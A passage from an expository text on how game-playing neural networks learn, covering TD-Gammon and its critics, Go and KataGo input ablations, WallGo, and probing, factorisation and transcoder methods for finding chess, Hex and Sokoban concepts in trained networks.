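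The network could play races badly despite having a racing detector because most ways of playing a given roll move the checkers the same total distance, and so leave the same lead. Knowing the lead helps a player decide whether to start a race, but gives little help in choosing a move once the race is on.

### Adding Neurogammon's features

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the raw board and trained the network by self-play again. Pollack and Blair list three of these features: whether a player has a prime (a solid wall of held points), the probability that the opponent will hit a blot, and the probability of escaping from behind the opponent's barrier. The best network won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon.

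Neurogammon had the same features, so its defeat suggests that self-play made better use of them than training on expert games did. The rise from 66.2% to 73% is harder to interpret, because the new network had 80 hidden units, twice as many as the largest network without the features, and trained on over 300,000 games. Tesauro had found that larger networks and longer training both improved play, and he reported no raw-board network of the same size. Some of the gain probably came from the features, but these results don't show how much.

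The new network also played Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, and lost 18 games to 13. Thirty-one games are too few to measure the difference between them, because a player as good as Robertie would do that badly or worse about one time in four. Robertie rated the network as a good average tournament player.

The name TD-Gammon refers to the networks with given features, from version 1.0 onwards, so they are not an example of expert play from the bare board. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1, which also searched two moves deep, lost a 40-game session to Robertie by one point.

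TD-Gammon changed how people play a few positions. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts had for thirty years used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, risking a hit for the chance to build a strong position quickly. Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon instead chose to move one of the two rearmost checkers. The program played out each option thousands of times with different dice, and the results supported its choice, but they depend partly on how the program plays, since it made the moves for both sides. A few top players then tried the new move and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 it had almost entirely replaced the old one. This is better evidence that the program had learned something about backgammon itself, although it doesn't show whether the given features or the hidden units were responsible.

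### Did the learning rule matter?

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair called temporal-difference learning "non-essential" to Tesauro's success and credited self-play and the nature of backgammon instead. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they softened the claim, acknowledging that temporal-difference learning had given some advantage.

They tested the idea with a much cruder way of learning, called hill-climbing. Their network had 20 hidden units and the same kind of input as Tesauro's, plus one input that signalled whether the game had become a pure race. All 3,980 weights started at zero. Training repeated three steps:

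1. Copy the current network and add a little random noise to every weight.
2. Play the copy against the original in pairs of games, using the same dice for both games in a pair and swapping which side moves first.
3. If the copy wins at least three games out of four, move the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's.

Later in training, the copy had to win five games out of six, and then seven out of eight. This procedure never assigns credit for a win to particular positions or weights. Even so, after 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%, which they believed was roughly the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks.

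The method was sensitive to its settings. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule, only one network was competitive. They then raised the winning requirement only when copies succeeded more than 15% of the time. All ten networks became competitive, though none was quite as good as the first.

Pollack and Blair argued that such a weak method can work in backgammon because a lucky roll can still turn the game round after a blunder. In many other games an early blunder settles the result, so the learner gets little from the moves that follow. Pollack and Blair took positions from their network's games against itself and played each one out with 200 sequences of dice. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move had consequences to learn from. The dice also keep self-play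 from settling into one narrow line of play, which happened in the game of fifteen counters.

The choice of opponent also affected learning. Pollack and Blair trained networks against three fixed opponents taken from different stages of their first run. Learning slowed against the weak opponent once the network was winning easily, and started very slowly against the strong one. A network that played against itself did better than those trained against the fixed opponents.

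In his reply, *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested his 1992 networks directly against Pubeval. Those with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of their games. The 20-unit network is the closest match to Pollack and Blair's, and Tesauro estimated that it would rate 400 to 550 points higher than theirs on the scale used for human players, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

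He suspected that hill-climbing had found only a weighted sum of the inputs. When he repeated the experiment, his best network reached 41%, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. Hidden units with small weights are almost useless because their output is nearly linear, so adding up many of them gives a result close to a plain weighted sum. For example, doubling a unit's weighted sum from 0.1 to 0.2 moves its output from 0.525 to 0.550, which doubles its distance from 0.5. Larger weights make the output less linear, and doubling the sum from 4 to 8 only moves it from 0.982 to 0.9997.

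Tesauro's other argument is weaker. Pubeval consists of two weighted sums, one for races and one for all other positions, so he took the hill-climbing network's failure to equal it as a sign that the network had learned no nonlinear structure. But the network could have learned some context-sensitive features and still played worse than Pubeval because its other weights were poor.

Tesauro and his critics, Pollack and Blair, disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In 1995 Tesauro had already listed the dice as a reason for TD-Gammon's success, because they vary the positions, bring games to an end and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Pollack and Blair's experiment shows that backgammon and self-play can be enough for even a crude learner to reach moderate strength. In Tesauro's retest, temporal-difference learning did much better, and its scores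 rose as he added hidden units, although the larger networks also trained for longer.

### Built-in structure in Go

Tesauro expected raw inputs to work less well in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it. A program that evaluates the board with a simple weighted sum might then play worse than a beginner, giving self-play a poor starting point.

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1993), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, had already struggled to adapt Tesauro's backgammon method to Go on a 9-by-9 board. In Go, players take turns placing stones and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. The researchers' first network connected 82 inputs to 40 hidden units and one output, and had no built-in knowledge of the board's layout. It trained by self-play with partly random moves, because Go has no dice to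 vary the games. After 659,000 games it could only just beat Wally, a weak public program.

Schraudolph and colleagues then built the structure of the game into the network without writing any features for it. If the colours of all the stones and the side to move were swapped, the network's evaluation automatically reversed. The network applied the same weights to every part of the board, as AlphaZero's convolutional layers do, with separate adjustments for each point to account for the edges. It also predicted who would end up with each point, whereas the first network had predicted only the final margin. Trained by self-play, the new network narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games, about 220 times fewer than the first network had needed. The researchers made these changes together, so the result does not show which mattered most.

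A similar network, with fewer than 500 weights, learned by playing other programs. It first played about 2,000 games against Wally and soon overtook the self-play version. It then began to adapt to Wally, and its results against a stronger commercial program, *The Many Faces of Go*, got worse. Some of what it had learned was evidently more useful against Wally than in Go generally. After a further 1,000 games against *Many Faces*, the network reliably beat that program at a low playing level.

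The weights on the direct connections from the board to the predicted ownership are easy to interpret. They are negative for a stone on the point itself and positive for stones around it. This pattern follows from the way players count the score, since a stone uses up a point of territory but helps secure the area nearby. As with Tesauro's drawings, caution is needed because the pattern covers only the part of the evaluation that bypasses the hidden layers.

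### Game-specific inputs and extra targets in KataGo

AlphaZero later mastered Go with almost no given features, but only after a great deal of computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which also starts from random play. KataGo passed the final strength of ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Its inputs include several features that Wu wrote for Go. They mark how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group of stones has, which areas no sequence of enemy moves could capture, and which stones the opponent can capture in a *ladder*, a chain of forced moves that can run diagonally across the whole board. A convolutional network needs many layers to follow a ladder, just as it does to follow a bishop's diagonal in chess.

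KataGo also learns to predict the final score, the owner of every point and the opponent's next move, in addition to the winner and the search's move probabilities. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo does not use these extra predictions when it plays. Training on them can therefore affect its moves only by changing the features it learns.

To measure the effect of these additions, Wu trained versions of KataGo in shorter runs of about two days, each with one component missing. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player with a 161-point lead should score about 72%.

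| Component removed | Elo rating | Training needed to reach that rating, relative to the full version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Game-specific inputs and two rules about passing | 1168 | 1.55 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Prediction of the opponent's next move | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1153 | 1.60 |

Removing the ownership and score targets did slightly more damage than removing the given features. Wu's explanation is that these targets help the network assign credit. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, it can learn from the result alone that its evaluation was too high, but not where it went wrong. The ownership target gives the final owner of each of the 361 points, and the largest errors are in that corner, so the corrections go to the weights that dealt with it. Schraudolph and colleagues had used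 the same idea in 1993. The idea also fits Grimm and colleagues' finding that an agent with more to predict has to represent more of the game.

In Wu's runs, such help was still improving the network at the end, when the programs were playing at close to human professional strength. Its benefit was not limited to the start, when the network was still learning what territory is.

These figures measure only the speed of learning over two days. A version without the given inputs might eventually catch up, as AlphaZero's success suggests. The test also removed all the game-specific inputs at once, along with the two passing rules, so it did not measure the effect of ladders or liberties separately. Faster learning does not guarantee sound judgement in every position, since KataGo has lost to opponents trained specifically to beat it.

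### Choosing inputs for a new game

In *WallZero*, Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program for WallGo and tested given inputs in small groups. The game has very little established theory, since a Netflix series had introduced it only the year before. Two players move stones on a 7-by-7 board, building a wall next to the stone after each move. The player whose stones end up enclosed with more territory wins.

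The basic version of the program received the stones, the walls and the side to move. The second version added the territory each side had enclosed, and the third added the squares each player could reach in one turn. The full version added the four most recent positions. Each pair of versions played 1,000 games. Starting from an empty board, the four versions, in that order, won an average of 10.65%, 27.05%, 79.43% and 82.87% of their games against the other three. The results were almost the same when the game began with four stones already in place.

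Reachability clearly made the largest difference, but the jump from 27% to 79% overstates it because the two averages are against different opponents. The second version played both versions that had the reachability input, while the third played only one. The small gain from adding history is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues trained the full version on rotated and reflected positions as well.

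The program could in principle have worked out reachability from the stones and walls, but all four versions had only one block of layers, which gives them little capacity to trace a two-step path around obstacles. A deeper network might gain much less from the same input. The ten-block version that won all eight of its games against two professional Go players had every input, and Chen and colleagues did not train a ten-block version without them for comparison.

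Even the basic version's inputs record which player built each wall, because Chen and colleagues thought this would reveal more about the players' intentions. The rules make this information irrelevant, since a wall blocks both sides equally and its builder has no effect on the score. But in self-play, the builder's identity may well help to predict what happens next, as the opponent's last move did in the counter game, and a network could come to rely on it.

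## Probing chess and Hex networks for human concepts

Measuring a program's strength with and without certain inputs shows how much those inputs help, but little about what the network computes for itself. Tesauro could draw the weights of individual hidden units and look for familiar ideas. AlphaZero's chess network has far too many units to inspect one by one, so McGrath and colleagues started from concepts that chess players already use and tested how accurately a simple formula could recover each one from the network's activations.

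### Training and scoring a probe

One of their concepts is a threat of mate in one. A position has it if the opponent could give mate immediately if the side to move passed its turn. In the position with White's rook on e1, the concept is present on Black's turn, because White could then mate by moving the rook to e8, but absent on White's turn, because Black has no mate. A computer can apply this definition to any position, so nobody has to label positions by hand.

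The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the positions and calculate the concept's value in each. McGrath and colleagues took theirs from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive and removed duplicates. They used up to 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, they made sure that half the positions had the concept.
2. Run every position through the network and record the activations of one layer.
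3. Fit a weighted sum of those activations that comes as close as possible to the concept's value.
4. Score the weighted sum on the test positions, which played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat this for the other layers and for networks saved at earlier stages of training (*checkpoints*), and compare the scores with those of control probes.

The probe's prediction is $g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z} + b$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Fitting it means minimising

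$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\Bigl(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\Bigr)$$

where $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$. For a yes-or-no concept, an S-shaped function first turns the weighted sum into a probability. The second term penalises weights in proportion to their size and drives most of them to exactly zero, so the probe is *sparse*, meaning that it uses only a small share of the activations. Without a penalty, a probe with a weight for each of a layer's 16,384 activations could fit accidental details of its training positions. McGrath and colleagues also wanted the probe to be simple, so that it would pick up what the network had computed instead of working out the concept itself.

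For concepts that take a range of values, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the true value in test position $m$, $g_m$ the prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average true value. Suppose that the true values in four positions are −2, 0, 1 and 5, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 2 and 3. The squared errors add up to 6. Always guessing the average, which is 1, would give 26, so $r^2$ is $1 - 6/26$, or about 0.77. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half that of guessing the average. The score for yes-or-no concepts runs from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, so 80% correct becomes 0.6.

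One baseline for these scores is the same kind of probe trained on the network's input. No layer can add information to the input, but it can put the information into a form that a weighted sum can read. No weighted sum of piece positions can detect mate threats in general, so if a probe does much better on a layer's activations than on the input, the network has done some of the computation needed to detect them. A second control replaces the concept with a random number for each position, to check that the probe cannot fit arbitrary labels. The earliest checkpoints provide a third comparison, because even layers with random weights turn the input into many new quantities, some of which may happen to help a probe.

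### What the chess network encodes, and when

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. These include separate versions for each side and phase of the game. They wrote another 116 themselves, mostly simpler facts such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once or whether a pawn has no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files.

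Probes predict Stockfish's total score for a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, in networks trained for at least 64,000 of the million steps. The $r^2$ is very low at first, starts to climb after about 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000. For many other concepts, it begins to rise at around 32,000 steps. AlphaZero had never seen a human game or a Stockfish score, so it must have learned something similar to the total score from the rules and game results alone. However, the total combines all the other Stockfish terms, so a high $r^2$ does not show which of them the network computes.

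Immediate threats, such as checks and possible captures of the queen, become easier to predict over several layers, because information needs several layers to cross the board. The score for mate threats keeps rising throughout the network. Detecting them requires accounting for the opponent's possible next moves. The network probably learned to do this by matching the search, which includes the opponent's replies. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself has learned to look at least one move ahead.

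Some concepts remain hard to predict at every layer. Many of these involve pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop. The network may not compute these concepts, or the penalty on the probe's weights may make them hard to detect, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs many weights to cover them all.

A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total was least accurate. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays them out first. AlphaZero's search has no rule for playing out captures and may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits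 from taking them into account. The probe's errors in these positions probably occur because the network computes something that Stockfish's formula leaves out.

### Concepts that fade in later layers

In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for two of Stockfish's terms about material peak in an early layer and then fall sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use the information and discard it, or keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot capture.

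A linear probe can miss a concept completely in one layer of a network while working very well in others. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games by predicting the next screen. In one late layer, a linear probe for the ball's position scored −0.27, which is worse than guessing the average, while a probe that was itself a small neural network scored 0.91. In most other places the two kinds of probe did about equally well, and in Pong linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 and 0.98. A more flexible probe can find concepts that a linear probe misses, but it is also better able to compute the concept itself.

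*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a chess network with 270 million weights, which plays at grandmaster level without search and did not learn by self-play. Lomasov and colleagues probed it using 1,500 positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). The best of their three types of probe detected the concepts with 77% to 86% accuracy. Accuracy was typically 70% to 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly "alien" and draw the bolder conclusion that playing well conflicts with representing chess as people do.

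The decline has more ordinary possible explanations. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used the fact that a knight has an outpost, it may no longer need to represent it. The experiment's design may also have inflated the early scores. This network receives a move along with the position, and the researchers recorded its activations for the move it chose. A probe for "advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn" could therefore succeed in an early layer by reading that move. A probe on the raw input would show how much this matters, but the main results compare only layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

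### Which concepts predict the value

To find out when material, king safety and mobility began to predict AlphaZero's value head, McGrath and colleagues used the formula

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{c} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ lists the values of several concepts in a position and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. They fitted new weights at each stage of training.

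When the only concepts were the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached the conventional piece values after about 128,000 steps. Beginners learn these values as a rule of thumb. AlphaZero arrived at much the same values without any human games, which suggests that they reflect chess itself more than the habits of human players.

McGrath and colleagues then used six Stockfish terms, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material began to gain weight at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. Control of space gained weight late, and its weight stayed small. A term that rewards certain mixes of pieces, such as having two bishops, contributed almost nothing.

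Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, found a similar order in games between successive versions of the network. He reviewed 100 random games from each pairing and gave his opinion before seeing the other results. In his view, the version with 16,000 training steps understood material only crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the one with 32,000 understood it well. He thought the version with 64,000 steps was better at king safety, and the one with 128,000 was better still at judging which attacks would work. His assessment matters because it is based on how the program played, whereas the regression could have picked up a pattern in the values that had no effect on the games.

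Even so, the weights do not show how the network calculates its value. A player with an extra queen usually has more mobility too, so the regression divides the credit between the two terms, and that division may not match anything inside the network. A concept that is decisive in a few positions and irrelevant in the rest can also get a weight near zero.

### Four training runs and the Ruy Lopez

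If learned features reflect the game, separate training runs should arrive at similar ones. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second run of AlphaZero that started from different random weights, and the results closely matched those from the first run.

The moves were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's e-pawn. Black can challenge the bishop with a pawn (3...a6) or attack White's own e-pawn with the other knight (3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence). After a million training steps, the policy heads from four runs gave these probabilities:

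| Black's reply | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

According to chess theory, there is no major difference between the two main replies. When neither move is clearly better, small accidents early in training probably determine which one the network plays, and self-play can then reinforce that choice.

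In the earliest recorded games, human players almost always began with 1. e4, and their range of first moves widened over the next five centuries. AlphaZero instead started training with all 20 first moves about equally likely and gradually dropped most of them. People long considered the Berlin Defence slightly worse for Black, but the AlphaZero training runs that came to prefer it did so soon after learning the basics.

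The concepts were therefore more repeatable than the choice of opening, as one would expect if they depend on the game itself rather than the particular games played. However, the evidence comes from only two runs with the same architecture and training settings, which could also lead two networks to learn similar features.

### Testing concepts in play on a Hex board

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of whether an agent acts on a concept. They used Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells. On their 9-by-9 board, Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom and White from left to right. Pieces never move, and a draw is impossible.

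The nine concepts are patterns that Hex players learn. In a *bridge*, two separated pieces of the same colour both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Three larger patterns work in a similar way, another connects a piece to the edge, and two concern *ladders*, which are forced sequences of moves along an edge. The last two concepts are kinds of cell where a player should not move. A *dead* cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result whoever fills it, and a *captured* cell is one that a player effectively owns already.

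The agent was an AlphaZero-style program that the researcher Jones had trained earlier. Its network has eight layers of 512 units, and the agent runs 64 simulations per move. It won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a strong Hex program. Black can always win with perfect play, so the agent made mistakes in the games it lost.

Unlike AlphaZero's chess network, the Hex network has no built-in knowledge of which cells are next to each other, so it had to learn this property of the game during training. Lovering and colleagues tracked this by comparing each cell's first-layer weights to find which cells the network treated as most alike. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, each cell's closest matches were nearly always its real neighbours.

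For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards per concept. To make boards with a concept, they placed its pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. Boards without the concept had the same numbers of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered, so a probe could not succeed just by counting pieces.

Their control came from research on language models. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a language-model probe can score well by memorising individual words, so researchers also train it on words with random labels. The Hex version moves the cells to random new positions, using the same rearrangement for every board. The shuffled boards contain the same information as the originals, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the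 real boards minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones.

Probes detected ladder patterns easily but did almost as well on the shuffled boards, so ladders had low selectivity. Ladders occur only along the edges, so they have few possible placements, and a probe can probably memorize them. Most of the other concepts had high selectivity. Patterns already connected to both edges, which win the game immediately, were easiest to detect in the last layers, while the same patterns without those connections were easiest to detect in the middle layers.

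To test whether the agent used a concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept on which it had to play the right move or lose. For example, the opponent fills one cell of a bridge, and the agent must fill the other. They ran these tests and the probes on 21 checkpoints (their appendix lists 20 for this agent). The agent began to pass more of the tests about halfway through training, and by the end it could use all seven concepts that help a player connect.

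The full program with tree search improved first, then the policy network on its own. The probes' accuracy also started to rise later than the search's success. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept and the network learns it by training to match the search's moves. The same cycle built up knowledge of the counter game from piles of 4 to piles of 12.

But the search must have relied partly on the network to make these discoveries. With only 64 simulations on a board of 81 cells, a search guided by random weights can barely try each move once, and the agent failed most of the tests early in training. The score of the correct move also began to stand out some time before the agent chose it regularly. By then the network had evidently learned something useful that the probes had not yet detected. The order of events also depends on how improvement is defined. Lovering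 and colleagues counted a 5% rise over the starting level as the first improvement in both probe accuracy and pass rate, although the two are on different scales.

They also acknowledge that the opponent is about to complete a winning chain in every test for helpful patterns. An agent that had learned to block such chains, but nothing about bridges or crescents, could therefore pass them all. Pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, though, so the patterns probably have some effect.

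### From decodable to used

The results for dead cells show that a network can encode a concept without the agent acting on it. Probes could detect dead cells, though less reliably than most other patterns. Yet at the end of training, the agent still filled dead or captured cells in 25% of the tests. It may have had no reason to avoid them, because AlphaZero's loss rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move is not penalized in a position that is already won. The agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations from one such endgame.

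*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had used the activations of Go networks to predict which technical terms human commentators would mention. It also describes how language models trained on Go can recommend a suitable move but explain it with the wrong terms. Playing well and representing a concept accurately therefore need to be tested separately.

McGrath and colleagues found a misleading correlation when they measured how individual activations vary with the pieces on the board, over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One first-layer unit responds to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with nothing on the six squares in front of them. The unit receives input from only those nine squares, but its activation also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8, because the pattern occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks are still in their corners. A probe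 for "rook on a1" could do better than chance with this unit alone. Testing the probe on new positions from the same archive would not expose the mistake, because the correlation would hold there too.

The balanced test sets can also make a probe seem better at detecting rare concepts than it would be in ordinary positions. Suppose that 1% of positions contain a mate threat, and that a probe is right 90% of the time both when there is a threat and when there is not. It scores 0.8 on a balanced set. Among 1,000 ordinary positions, however, it finds 9 of the 10 threats and raises 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. A network that relied on this quantity alone would detect threats far more often than they occur.

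Sparsity causes errors in the opposite direction. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of 64 units, one per square, in which a unit is active if the opponent's queen stands on its square and the player can capture it. Together the units show whether the player can capture the queen, but a sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where queens often get captured, and miss the rest. The difference in material is a real case. It is a weighted sum of the input, so a probe without a sparsity penalty could calculate it perfectly from the input alone. Their sparse probes could predict it only after training, and did better in later layers. They take this as a sign that the trained network stores the difference compactly, in a few activations. The low scores at the start come from the penalty, since the input already contains the information.

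The choice of concepts limits what probes can find. A low score for Stockfish's threats term might mean that the network overlooks threats, or that it weighs them differently from Stockfish's programmers. The high scores for more specific threats, such as mate and queen captures, make the second explanation more likely. No probe can find properties that nobody has thought to define, and McGrath and colleagues tried matrix factorisation to look for those.

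McGrath and colleagues used the same human games for every checkpoint, so any change in score came from the network and not from the positions. Human games also help guard against shortcuts that work only in self-play. In the counter game, for example, positions from other people's games would expose the shortcut network, because the last move would no longer reveal whether the pile is a multiple of four. But human games have their own regularities, as in the example of the rooks in their corners.

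Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions, dropping from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, and Lomasov and colleagues inferred that the network relies on memorised patterns. The network's play supports this inference, since it falls from grandmaster level to something closer to amateur level in Chess960. The probe results are weaker evidence, because the probes had also learned only from standard positions and may themselves have failed to generalise. Training them on Chess960 did not help much, but 240 positions are very few for fitting weights to 1,024 activations.

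Probes can test for an agent's future moves as well as for concepts about the current position. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had learned from reward, with no tree search and no built-in model of the game. For each square, one concept records whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another records whether the agent itself will step onto the square, and in which direction. Because the labels depend on the agent's later moves, the researchers could assign them only after it had finished playing.

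Their smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question and had 160 weights, yet they predicted both concepts far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely improved the probes on activations but considerably helped those on the raw board, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at the matching place in its layers. The labels cover everything up to the end of the puzzle, not only the agent's next move, which must be recoverable from the activations in some form because they produce it. Bush and colleagues then altered the activations and could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan, which is direct evidence that the agent uses what the probes had decoded.

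## Extracting features without naming them in advance

Probes can only test for properties that someone has already defined. In the game of fifteen counters, a researcher who didn't know the winning strategy might probe for whether the pile is even. If the network computes the pile's remainder after division by four, this probe could succeed perfectly, because the pile is even whenever the remainder is 0 or 2. The researcher would have found a property that isn't enough to determine who wins, and would have no hint that the remainder matters.

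McGrath and colleagues found that, for many chess concepts, probe scores rose quickly over about the first ten layers of AlphaZero and then levelled off or fell. They concluded that their list of concepts covered only what the earlier layers compute. The later layers may select the move or compute features that were not on the list. Other methods start from the activations instead of a list of concepts, although people still have to interpret the results.

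### Matrix factorisation

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates a table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables, with no negative numbers in any of them. For AlphaZero, the large table could have a row for each square of each position and a column for each of the 256 activations at that square:

$$Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega \ge 0,\quad F \ge 0$$

Each row of $F$ is a *factor*, a fixed pattern across the 256 activations. Each number in $\Omega$ is the amount of one factor on one square. If each square had only three activations, the factors might be (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). A square with activations (2, 3, 7) would then contain 2 of the first factor and 3 of the second. Factors cannot cancel each other out, so each one tends to describe a separate part of the activations.

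To interpret a factor, researchers can plot its strength on each square of a chessboard. Suppose White's rook is on e1 and the factor is strong on exactly the twelve squares the rook can move to. The factor might mark rook moves. Researchers could test this guess on positions with the rook elsewhere, and use positions with a queen to check whether the factor marks straight-line moves by any piece.

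McGrath and colleagues applied this method to AlphaZero and published an interactive display of all the factors. They could interpret several factors, but most of those in later layers remained unexplained. The probes had also left gaps in explaining these layers. This may be because researchers have to choose the number of factors in advance, and if they choose too few, unrelated features end up in the same factor.

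### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A network may represent more features than it has units, because most features are absent from any one position. This is called *superposition*. Each feature is then a direction, meaning a pattern across many units. These patterns overlap, so a single unit responds to several unrelated features. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a list of candidate directions, called a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has units.

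The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the network's activations $h$ into a list $z$ of feature activations, none of them negative. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, $\hat h$. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat h - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\beta$, encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time.

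Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reconstruct the activations exactly, with feature activations of 3 and 4. The third does so alone, with a feature activation of 5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single direction, so the autoencoder's loss is lower with the single direction. The autoencoder also lowers that feature's activation slightly, to 4.95, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

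A *transcoder* has the same structure, but it predicts the output of one part of a network from that part's input. Its features therefore describe a step in the network's computation. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit:

$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\hat y$ is the predicted output, and $W_E$, $W_D$, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned weights. Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

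### Features in a chess transformer

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero family. They say the family is trained by AlphaZero's method of self-play with tree search, but give no details of BT4's own training.

BT4 is a *transformer*, a type of network whose layers each have two steps. In the *attention* step, each square collects information from other squares anywhere on the board. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each square separately. BT4 has 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. Without search, it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles, and it won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

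Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP and a similar sparse model for each attention step. The attention features also show which squares their information came from. Each model has 16,384 features, and 30 of them are active on each square. They trained the models on 800 million squares (12.5 million positions) from games on the website Lichess.

To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active and wrote a rule for what it seemed to detect. They then measured the rule's *precision*, the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and its *recall*, the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature was active. Some of the results were:

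| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The destination of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
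| A square of the same colour as the king's own square | 100% | 8.6% |

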